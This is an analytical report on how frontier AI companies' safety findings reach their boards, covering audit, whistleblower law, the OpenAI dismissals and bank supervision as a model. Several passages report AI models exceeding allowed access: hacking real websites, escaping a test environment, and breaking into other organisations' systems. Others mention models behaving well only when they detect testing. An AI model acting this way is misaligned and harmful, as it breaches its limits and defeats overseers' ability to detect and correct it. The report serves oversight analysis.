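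The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure as more serious. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic through the platforms that collect human feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The policy requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, so a failure like this should be reported to the directors. But Anthropic completed the February report while the filters were still off. If nobody had noticed the gap by then, the report could not have informed the directors of it.

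Mowshowitz similarly questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a badly misbehaving model. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the report's main risks. As he understands it, Anthropic left them out because they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The exclusion matters because the Risk Report is the main safety document that managers must send to the board. After a summer in which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems, directors would presumably want regular reports on cyberattacks too.

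The LTBT had not used its new power to request an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees should at least request one next time, and the filter gap and METR's earlier criticism support his view. The trustees may have had good reasons for not requesting a review, but they have not explained them publicly.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The LTBT's main power is to elect and remove some of the board's directors. This power comes from a special share, called Class T, which brings the trust no money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the power grew in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. In December 2023 the trust elected one of the five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

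Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports, based on the prospectus, that the trust's directors make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Authorised seats can be empty, so the trust's directors may not outnumber the other serving directors. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a Fortune story from a few days before the filing, still said the trust would eventually have a majority.

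A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the CEO, the president or any other employee, and NDTV Profit finds no direct power to do so in the prospectus. Trustees alarmed by a Risk Report would have to persuade the directors to act or elect new directors themselves. That might take weeks, and a release decision could be made much sooner.

Anthropic's seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The CEO is one of the seven, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. She also sits on the nominations and governance committee, which Nasdaq rules normally reserve for independent directors.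 Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The prospectus also disclosed a board committee for safety and risk. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since drug companies must prove their products safe before selling them, but neither man comes from AI research. The July 2026 policy requires managers to send Risk Reports to the whole board and does not mention the committee. The committee may well study the reports first, but no published rule requires it to.

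Critics question whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right expertise. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 its named members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One of the five places was apparently vacant. The trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

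Anthropic defends its choice of trustees by pointing to their broader experience. It wants the trust to combine knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Stubbs joined, the company noted that he had written about how AI models can give different answers to the same question, which makes research that relies on them hard to reproduce. That work is relevant to judging whether an evaluation result is reliable. A physicist may well spot a badly designed test, and a former central banker knows how supervisors deal with banks that understate their risks. But neither has the experience of an alignment researcher, who might recognise that a model had behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

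Another complaint is that Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic has acknowledged that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and it justified this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. Without the agreement, outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be. The prospectus disclosed more of the arrangement, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In the filing, as quoted by The Standard, Anthropic says it is planning for the end of the trust's special share in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company declined to comment further. If the founders can overrule the trustees, the trustees' leverage over a disputed release depends partly on how willing the founders are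 to do so.

### Google and Alphabet

At Google, findings go to councils of senior staff, according to the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Evaluators use alert thresholds, which are test results chosen to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a response plan. A council such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council then reviews and approves the plan. If the model has already reached the dangerous capability, Google may release it generally only after the appropriate body has accepted the case that it is safe.

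These councils are part of management. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The February 2025 framework does not require any of the councils to report to Alphabet's board.

At Alphabet, findings would most likely go to the board's Audit and Compliance Committee, which reviews the company's major risks. In 2024 the investor Trillium Asset Management proposed amending the committee's charter to cover AI explicitly. The board opposed the proposal, and shareholders voted it down. The committee's general duty to review major risks can include AI, but it does not specify which findings the head of a DeepMind council should send or how soon.

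### Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 also leaves the release decision to management. Research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and other specialists review their work where necessary. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires stronger safeguards. The framework gives directors no part in this. Major risks in general can reach the board through its Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, but the framework does not direct safety findings there. Mark Zuckerberg is CEO, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that tried to stop a release against his wishes.

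xAI has published even less about who receives its findings. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 it said that it intended to name people responsible for particular risks, but it described no report from them to directors. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so final authority now lies with a board that also oversees rockets and satellites. Elon Musk, who runs both businesses, has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to Mowshowitz, who considers this a serious mistake. It also creates a practical problem for reporting, since directors who wanted an assessment independent of the product teams would not know whom to ask.

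Nvidia is best known for its chips but also trains models. Its 2025 frontier risk assessment matches the level of approval to the risk. The head of the business unit approves the assessment of a fairly risky model, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, approves assessments at the highest risk level. The ethics committee is a company committee, not a board committee, and the document does not provide for a report to directors. Nvidia releases many of its models for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards, so its directors would need to see a serious finding before release to act on it.

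All four companies promised an independent board committee in the White House accord. Safety staff would then have somewhere to send their findings, but each company would still have to decide what they must report.

### What the comparative scores measure

The most detailed comparison of these rules is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). Its graders checked the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for governing them. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

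Anthropic's score for board-level risk committees is already out of date, because the company has since disclosed a safety and risk committee. Even with current scores, graders who rely on published frameworks can check what a company has promised but not whether it keeps the promise. Anyone grading Anthropic's published safeguards in late 2025, for example, could not have known that its filters were off for some traffic. Graders would also give Google no credit if an unpublished internal rule required its executives to brief Alphabet's directors on every major model. A low score is therefore good evidence that a company has made no public commitment, but weaker evidence that its directors are uninformed.

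The table below compares the published rules, with OpenAI included for reference. For Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia it uses their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Sender | Recipient | Trigger or frequency | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CEO and RSO | Board and LTBT | After approving each Risk Report, every three to six months | CEO and RSO; the board by overruling them; the board or the LTBT by withholding approval if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
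| OpenAI | Management | Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases; other reports on request | CEO; Safety and Security Committee |
| Google | Staff who write the response plan | Management councils; no route to Alphabet's board specified | When a model reaches an alert threshold | The responsible council |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Leadership team; no route to the board specified | Before release | Leadership team |
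| xAI | Not specified | No route to the board specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Nvidia | Model's development team | Business unit head or an independent company committee; no route to the board specified | Before release, depending on the model's risk level | Business unit head or that committee |

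## Channels that bypass management: internal audit and staff reports

Under the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, managers handle a safety finding before any director sees it, so some findings may never reach the board. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a serious finding has to get past three managers and that each passes it on with a probability of 0.9. The probability that it reaches the board is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, so directors would never hear of roughly one serious finding in four.

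Suppose the company adds a separate channel that works only half the time, such as an auditor who reports to directors. The board then misses the finding only if both channels fail, which has a probability of 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.14. Even an unreliable second channel therefore halves the number of lost findings.

This holds only if the two routes fail independently. Suppose the most senior of the three managers must also approve whatever the second channel sends to the board. If this executive blocks a finding, neither route works. If the executive lets it through, the board still misses it when either of the two lower managers stops it (a probability of 0.19) and the second channel also fails. The probability that the finding reaches the board is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.5), or about 0.81, so the second channel adds 0.09 instead of 0.14.

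The difference is much larger for findings that the executive would rather hide, such as evidence that they broke policy themselves. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for an executive who forwards only half of such findings.

| Probability that the senior executive passes the finding on | Management line alone | With an independent second channel | With a second channel that the same executive controls |
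|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI developer. Managers are more likely to hold back findings that would be expensive to act on, so the second row is more realistic than the first for a finding that threatens a launch. The second channel's independence therefore matters more than its general reliability.

### How an internal audit works

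Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, is the most established way of getting information to directors without managers filtering it. The board approves a short charter that sets out what the auditors may examine, gives them access to the company's records, staff and systems, and makes the chief auditor answerable to a board committee. A manager who refuses to hand over test logs is then defying the board, not just another department.

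Each year the chief auditor identifies the areas where a failure would do the most harm, proposes which of them to examine, and submits the plan to the board or its committee for approval. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of risk-based plan with auditing every department in rotation. Executives can suggest topics, but they cannot quietly keep the auditors away from an awkward one.

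If the plan includes the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, the auditors first establish what the company has promised, for example that the filters cover all use of the model. They then list every route by which people reach the model, send test requests through each route or sample its logs, and compare the results with the promise. This kind of audit might well have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters if the auditors had drawn up their own list of routes, but they would probably have missed it too if they had copied the list from the team that ran the filters.

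The auditors write down what they found, what caused it and how serious it is. They usually show a draft to the managers, who can correct errors in it and commit to a repair by a certain date. Managers can also press for softer wording at this stage. The final report goes to the committee with a rating, on a scale such as satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory. The rating helps directors with little technical knowledge decide which of thirty reports to read closely. After the repair deadline, the auditors repeat the test and tell the committee if the fault is still there.

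The committee also approves the chief auditor's appointment, dismissal and pay. Otherwise, an executive who blocks a finding in the management line could also block the audit.

### The case for auditors at AI developers

Schuett first argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers should set up an internal audit function, and he still calls it an "obvious first step", though perhaps not a sufficient one. He expects auditors to identify risk management practices that don't work and to give the board a more accurate picture of the risk. He also suggests that whistleblowers could contact them. An evaluator whose manager has shelved a result could take it to an auditor, who reports to directors and has the right to see the test logs. The auditor could check the claim, so the directors would not have to weigh an employee's word against an executive's.

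The evidence for these benefits comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance, and another that found audits of computer systems can improve information security. Well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors, so the associations do not show that the auditors caused the improvement. The studies also provide little evidence about whether an auditor could judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

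Gomez and colleagues discuss what the auditors would examine. A model-level audit checks the model itself, for instance whether a capability test measures what it is meant to measure. A system-level audit checks the controls around the model, such as monitoring, access rights, incident response and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A governance-level audit checks how decisions are made, including whether staff escalate problems and whether anyone has overridden a release rule.

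Model-level audits provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their conclusions also go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Governance-level audits are cheaper and their conclusions last longer. Combining all the levels costs the most, but one audit may catch what another missed.

The failures of 2026 strengthen the case for auditing more than the models themselves. A perfect evaluation of the models would not have revealed the weak test environment at OpenAI or the filter gap at Anthropic, but a system-level audit might have. A governance-level audit would be the most useful for checking how findings reach the board. An auditor could pick twenty findings from the past year, trace how far up each was reported, and ask why some went no further.

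The company also has to decide whether its own employees or an outside firm will do the audits. Employees know the systems and keep sensitive information in-house, but they depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is less dependent, though it needs access to sensitive material and presumably wants its contract renewed. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The chief auditor could then review the most secret material personally and give the specialists only what they need.

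Secrecy is a serious constraint, because an auditor with full access could leak anything they read. Gomez and colleagues list several ways to limit this risk. The company can give some auditors more access than others, let them study material only in a secure room, or restrict how long they have access and how much they can retrieve, though each restriction also limits what they can find.

How much an audit can establish depends on the evidence the auditors see. Auditors who have read only the safety framework and the organisation chart can confirm that rules exist. If they also have incident records and interviews with staff, they can judge whether people follow the rules. They generally need logs, test results or code to judge whether a technical control works. A committee should therefore ask what evidence supports a favourable rating, because a finding of no problems means very little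 if the auditor saw only policies.

Audits are harder to time at an AI developer than at most companies. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of roughly one major model release every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model could be three releases out of date. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. A company might review its escalation rules once a year, check its monitoring continuously and order a rapid review after an incident.

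### Objections to internal audit

The most obvious difficulty is expertise, and Schuett concedes that the benefits depend on whether the individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Outside specialists would help, and so would starting with the controls around the model, since auditors who already know how to test access rights and incident response at a bank could do much of that work at OpenAI. But a company that starts with those controls will still lack a second opinion on its hardest technical judgements, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

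Auditors might also confirm that every required document exists without noticing that the documents are poor. Choosing audit subjects by risk and testing controls in live operation reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. When Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026, for example, an auditor could have confirmed that staff applied the new definition correctly without asking whether it was sensible, so directors would still have had to ask that themselves.

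A more serious objection is that management can capture the auditors. Chief auditors work alongside executives every day and may want a job from them later. Schuett acknowledges the problem, and Gomez and colleagues add that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. The standard remedy, having the auditor report to the board, helps less where founders are also powerful on the board. At Anthropic, for example, the president is a co-founder and chairs the board, so a chief auditor would need to report to a committee without executives to gain much independence.

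Audits also slow work down, as Schuett accepts. Explaining tests to an auditor takes safety staff away from running them. Developers already let outside organisations evaluate their models before release, and Gomez and colleagues argue that this reduces the added burden of model-level audits because much of the necessary process exists.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit function that covers its safety framework. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have internal audit departments, but no public evidence shows that these departments examine how the companies test models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not announced an internal audit function, though they may have one that they haven't publicised. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that developers had commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certifications,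 but found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks.

### The channel that California requires

Employees may know about problems that an audit plan did not anticipate. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, has required the largest developers to give some employees a way to report such problems. The requirement covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

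As enacted, the law protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Evaluators and red-team members should qualify, but an engineer in the sales department who notices that a filter is off may not. Because the law refers to employees, it probably also excludes the contractors who used Anthropic's unfiltered models.

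The developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can use the process to report a breach of the framework without showing that anyone was in danger.

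Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. This makes it harder for the company to ignore a complaint until the employee gives up. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

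The quarterly rule goes further than either company's release procedure because it puts employees' reports in front of directors even if no manager thinks them important. But a report could wait almost three months, and the company could release a model in the meantime. The act also does not specify who prepares the quarterly file. If the general counsel does it and reports to the CEO, the channel still runs through management. The exception protects an employee who accuses the CEO by name, but not one who criticises a launch decision without alleging wrongdoing, so the CEO may read that complaint.

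Anonymity may also offer little protection. If only four people worked on a test, a report that describes it narrows the search for its author to those four. The law therefore also bans retaliation. A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing such a danger or violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. These disclosures are protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, which is a stricter standard than good faith. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

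### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise their staff

Both companies had reporting policies before the law took effect. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously notify the RSO of possible breaches and could take complaints about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. It also promised to protect them from retaliation. Under the version in force since July 2026, the board receives a quarterly update on possible breaches.

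The RSO is an awkward choice to receive these complaints. An employee who believes that the RSO and the CEO approved a release too early would have to complain to one of them, unless the complaint counts as one about the RSO's conduct. A board member or a chief auditor would be a better first recipient.

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Its Preparedness Framework allows any employee to use this policy to report possible breaches of the framework or concerns about how the company is applying it. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports and correcting the problems it confirms, but the framework does not require that the SSC see them. As written, OpenAI's channel accepts a wider range of complaints than Anthropic's, but Anthropic is clearer about when directors hear of them.

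Contracts can undermine policies like these. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never enforced them. Anthropic's 2024 policy ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

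### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of how reliable such promises are. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

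Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all pressed for things that could slow OpenAI down or expose its secrets. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers) is no longer readable by humans. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he wrote a proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak said he had warned internally that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outside groups. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

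On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a secret technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team suspected that information had gone through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. The team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

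Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the researchers say they never shared any outside the company. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had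 given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the company within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

On 8 October the three published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as another body with oversight responsibility for safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that they had followed the company's rules at the time. They said that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared "board-level memo",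 which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of continuing access for outside evaluators, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked the company to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside it. They did not ask for their jobs back, but they did ask the recipients to share the letter widely within OpenAI.

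OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a public statement, which Financial Express printed in full. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also agreed with the researchers that preserving the ability to monitor models requires an industry-wide commitment. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to the communication with METR. This contradicts what Korbak says he was told when he lost his job.

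The SSC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its proceedings are confidential, so it may have replied privately or opened its own inquiry. It could at least have examined the evidence that OpenAI would not publish. Directors independent of management could then have said whether the investigation was fair.

The claim that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns was already in dispute. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason for his dismissal was that he had taken security concerns directly to the board. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* finds this credible. OpenAI's 2024 account does not support it, and outsiders cannot determine who is right.

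OpenAI also had a reasonable case in 2026. If a company cannot keep its model designs secret, less careful competitors may get them, so it has to be able to dismiss people who break secrecy rules, even those who do valuable safety work. It may also have legal and personal reasons for not publishing what it found. Mowshowitz accepts this possibility, although most of the outsiders he followed believed the researchers.

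Employees still at OpenAI know less about the dismissals than management does. An evaluator with an unwelcome result cannot check whether the three did something seriously wrong, but knows that they were outspoken and are gone. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he is an interested party, but the fear is plausible under either account of the dismissals. In the earlier arithmetic, if fear cuts the second channel's chance of working from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability that the board hears of a serious finding falls from 0.86 to about 0.78. Most of the second channel's benefit is lost, even though the hotline, the policy and the legal right remain.

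SB 53 might not have helped the three, although their work probably made them covered employees. The law protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to METR or Redwood Research. OpenAI also says that it dismissed them over sensitive information, not for reporting a danger. Balesni's conversation with the board member might qualify as a protected disclosure if he described a specific danger to the public, but he would then have to show that it contributed to his dismissal. A law that covered disclosures to approved outside evaluators, or a written rule on what employees may tell them, would have reduced this uncertainty.

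On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer.

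The same letter described an earlier warning, which is stronger evidence that a finding can fail to reach the board. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to the letter, which cites The New York Times. The California Attorney General's lawsuit of 16 November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

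If the two employees were covered by SB 53 and had used its anonymous process, OpenAI would have had to share their warning with its directors within a quarter. The law imposes no such duty when an employee only talks to an executive. Neither OpenAI nor the lawmakers have said which route the employees used, or whether any director knew of the warning before July.

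## How bank examiners put their findings before directors

US government examiners can put a finding before a bank's directors in writing, even if the executives would rather keep it to themselves. This gives directors a second channel that management doesn't control, which in the earlier arithmetic helped most when an executive had something to hide. Three federal agencies do this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks, as well as some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks and insures deposits.

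Bank regulators sort examiners' findings by seriousness, and examiners send only some of them to directors. Since late 2025, regulators have required a finding to be more serious than before to be one that must go to the board.

### Kinds of finding

The basic unit is the Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), a written finding of a problem that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* (2013), a letter to its examiners usually called SR 13-13, set the terms its staff use. An MRA describes an important problem that the bank has a reasonable period to solve, while a Matter Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIA) describes one that it must start solving at once.

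Examiners issue an MRIA if a problem could seriously threaten the bank's safety and soundness, meaning its ability to stay solvent and repay its depositors. They also issue one for a significant breach of the law, a problem that could cause consumers significant harm, or an earlier criticism, such as an MRA, that has become more important because the bank did too little about it.

The FDIC used to call its serious findings "matters requiring board attention" (MRBAs). These were problems that took more work than a bank's ordinary corrections and needed the directors' involvement. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) now replace them, under a rule that the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly in August 2026. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026), the published text of that rule, explains why the FDIC rejected a request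 to keep the old name. The request came from someone who feared that banks would treat an MRA as optional guidance, and the FDIC answered that the rule requires banks to act on it. Although the new name no longer mentions the board, the two agencies still describe an MRA as a concern serious enough to require presentation to the board.

Examiners record less serious weaknesses as supervisory observations, which the bank is free to ignore. The OCC also has a category called "other violations" for breaches of banking law too minor for an MRA. The table shows who receives each kind of finding.

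| Finding | Recipient | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| MRIA (Federal Reserve) | Board or a senior board committee | Start correcting the problem immediately; the board replies in writing |
| MRA (Federal Reserve) | Board or a senior board committee | Correct the problem within a stated period; the board replies in writing |
| MRA (OCC) | Board and management | Correct the problem by an agreed date |
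| Other violation (OCC) | The bank, in an appendix to the report or letter | Correct the violation, without having to submit a plan or report back |
| Supervisory observation (OCC) | Senior executives; the board only in exceptional circumstances | Nothing |

### From the examination to the board's reply

A bank in satisfactory condition generally receives a new overall rating every 12 to 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. Examiners monitor the largest banks continuously and conduct several examinations a year. Each examination usually covers one subject, such as the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits. Examiners read internal reports, test samples of loans or transactions and interview staff.

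When an examination ends, the examiners present their findings to management at an exit meeting, where executives can correct factual errors and explain what they have already begun to fix. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo to staff from the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division, now requires the criticisms at the final exit meeting to match those in the written report in every material respect. This protects executives from new criticisms that appear only in the report. It should also help directors, since examiners have less room to soften a finding between the meeting and the report the board reads.

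The examiners then write a report of examination or, after a narrower review, a supervisory letter. Under SR 13-13, the report generally goes to the board or to a committee such as audit or risk that meets regularly, keeps minutes and reports to the full board. At large banks, examiners also combine the year's open findings in an annual report, which may group them by theme. Grouping can show a director that six letters about different computer systems all concern the same weakness.

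At the OCC, the examiner in charge sends MRAs to both the board and management in a formal written communication. *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC's examiner manual, tells examiners to write clearly enough that directors and managers can easily understand the concern. No one at the bank, including the CEO, summarises the communication before directors receive it. An OpenAI director, by contrast, depends on management's briefing or has to ask for the underlying report.

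Examiners also meet directors in person when necessary. In *What the Agencies’ Supervisory Changes Mean for Bank Directors*, Clegg, a lawyer for banks who used to work in enforcement at the OCC, advises boards to ask for meetings beyond the routine exit meeting if they don't understand a problem or how to solve it. Directors can then ask how confident the examiners are and how the bank compares with others, which a written finding may not cover.

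Reports of examination have traditionally included a page that directors sign to confirm they have personally reviewed the contents. A signature makes it hard for a director to claim later that the report never arrived, though it doesn't prove that the director read it carefully or understood it.

Under the guidance attached to SR 13-13, the Federal Reserve then requires the bank's board to respond in writing. For an MRIA, the board must state what the bank has done or will do, and by when. For an MRA, it must describe the bank's plan, its progress and how the bank resolved the problem. If the fix will take longer than one examination cycle, the plan should include interim targets.

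The OCC asks management for the commitment instead. If managers can't say during the examination how they will correct the problem, they have 30 days from receiving the written finding to tell the OCC. The board has to make sure that they do what they promised. Managers will usually draft the board's letter to the Federal Reserve too, which narrows the difference between the two approaches. But directors who must send a letter in their own name have a reason to read it, and they may notice a deadline that the bank is unlikely to meet.

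### The OCC's five-part format

OCC examiners write every MRA in five parts, called the Five Cs: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. The OCC first published the manual that governs this format on 27 August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). The following invented example is about a bank that lends to the owners of office buildings.

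| Part | Content of the finding |
|---|---|
| Concern | In the past year, the bank renewed 40 of its 60 largest office loans without a new valuation of the buildings. This is contrary to prudent lending practice and could hide losses large enough to harm the bank materially. |
| Cause | Loan officers earn bonuses for renewals, and nobody outside their department checks the valuations. The head of property lending approved the renewals. |
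| Consequence | If office prices have fallen by 30 per cent, the bank could lose a quarter of its capital. |
| Corrective action | The board and management must establish what the buildings are worth now, record any losses and set up an independent check on renewals. |
| Commitment | The chief credit officer will complete the valuations by 31 March and start the independent check by 30 June. |

Each MRA covers a single concern, so a bank can't fix the easy half of a finding and report progress on the whole. Examiners must name the people responsible whenever possible. They must not write that directors "should" do something or that the OCC "recommends" it, because the bank might then treat the action as optional. They also must not prescribe in detail how the bank fixes the problem. In the example, they could insist on current valuations but would let the bank choose the valuer.

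If the cause of a problem is still unknown, the examiners tell management to find it as part of the repair, because an obvious fix may leave the cause in place. The bank in the example could value all 60 buildings within a month and have the same problem a year later if its loan officers still earned bonuses for quick renewals.

A director can use a finding like this without being an expert on property. The consequence gives the possible loss as a share of the bank's capital, and the commitment gives a name and two dates. At the first meeting after 31 March, any director can ask the chief credit officer for the valuations. However, the format doesn't help directors judge whether the examiners are right. A bank that disagrees has to argue its case with the examiners or appeal.

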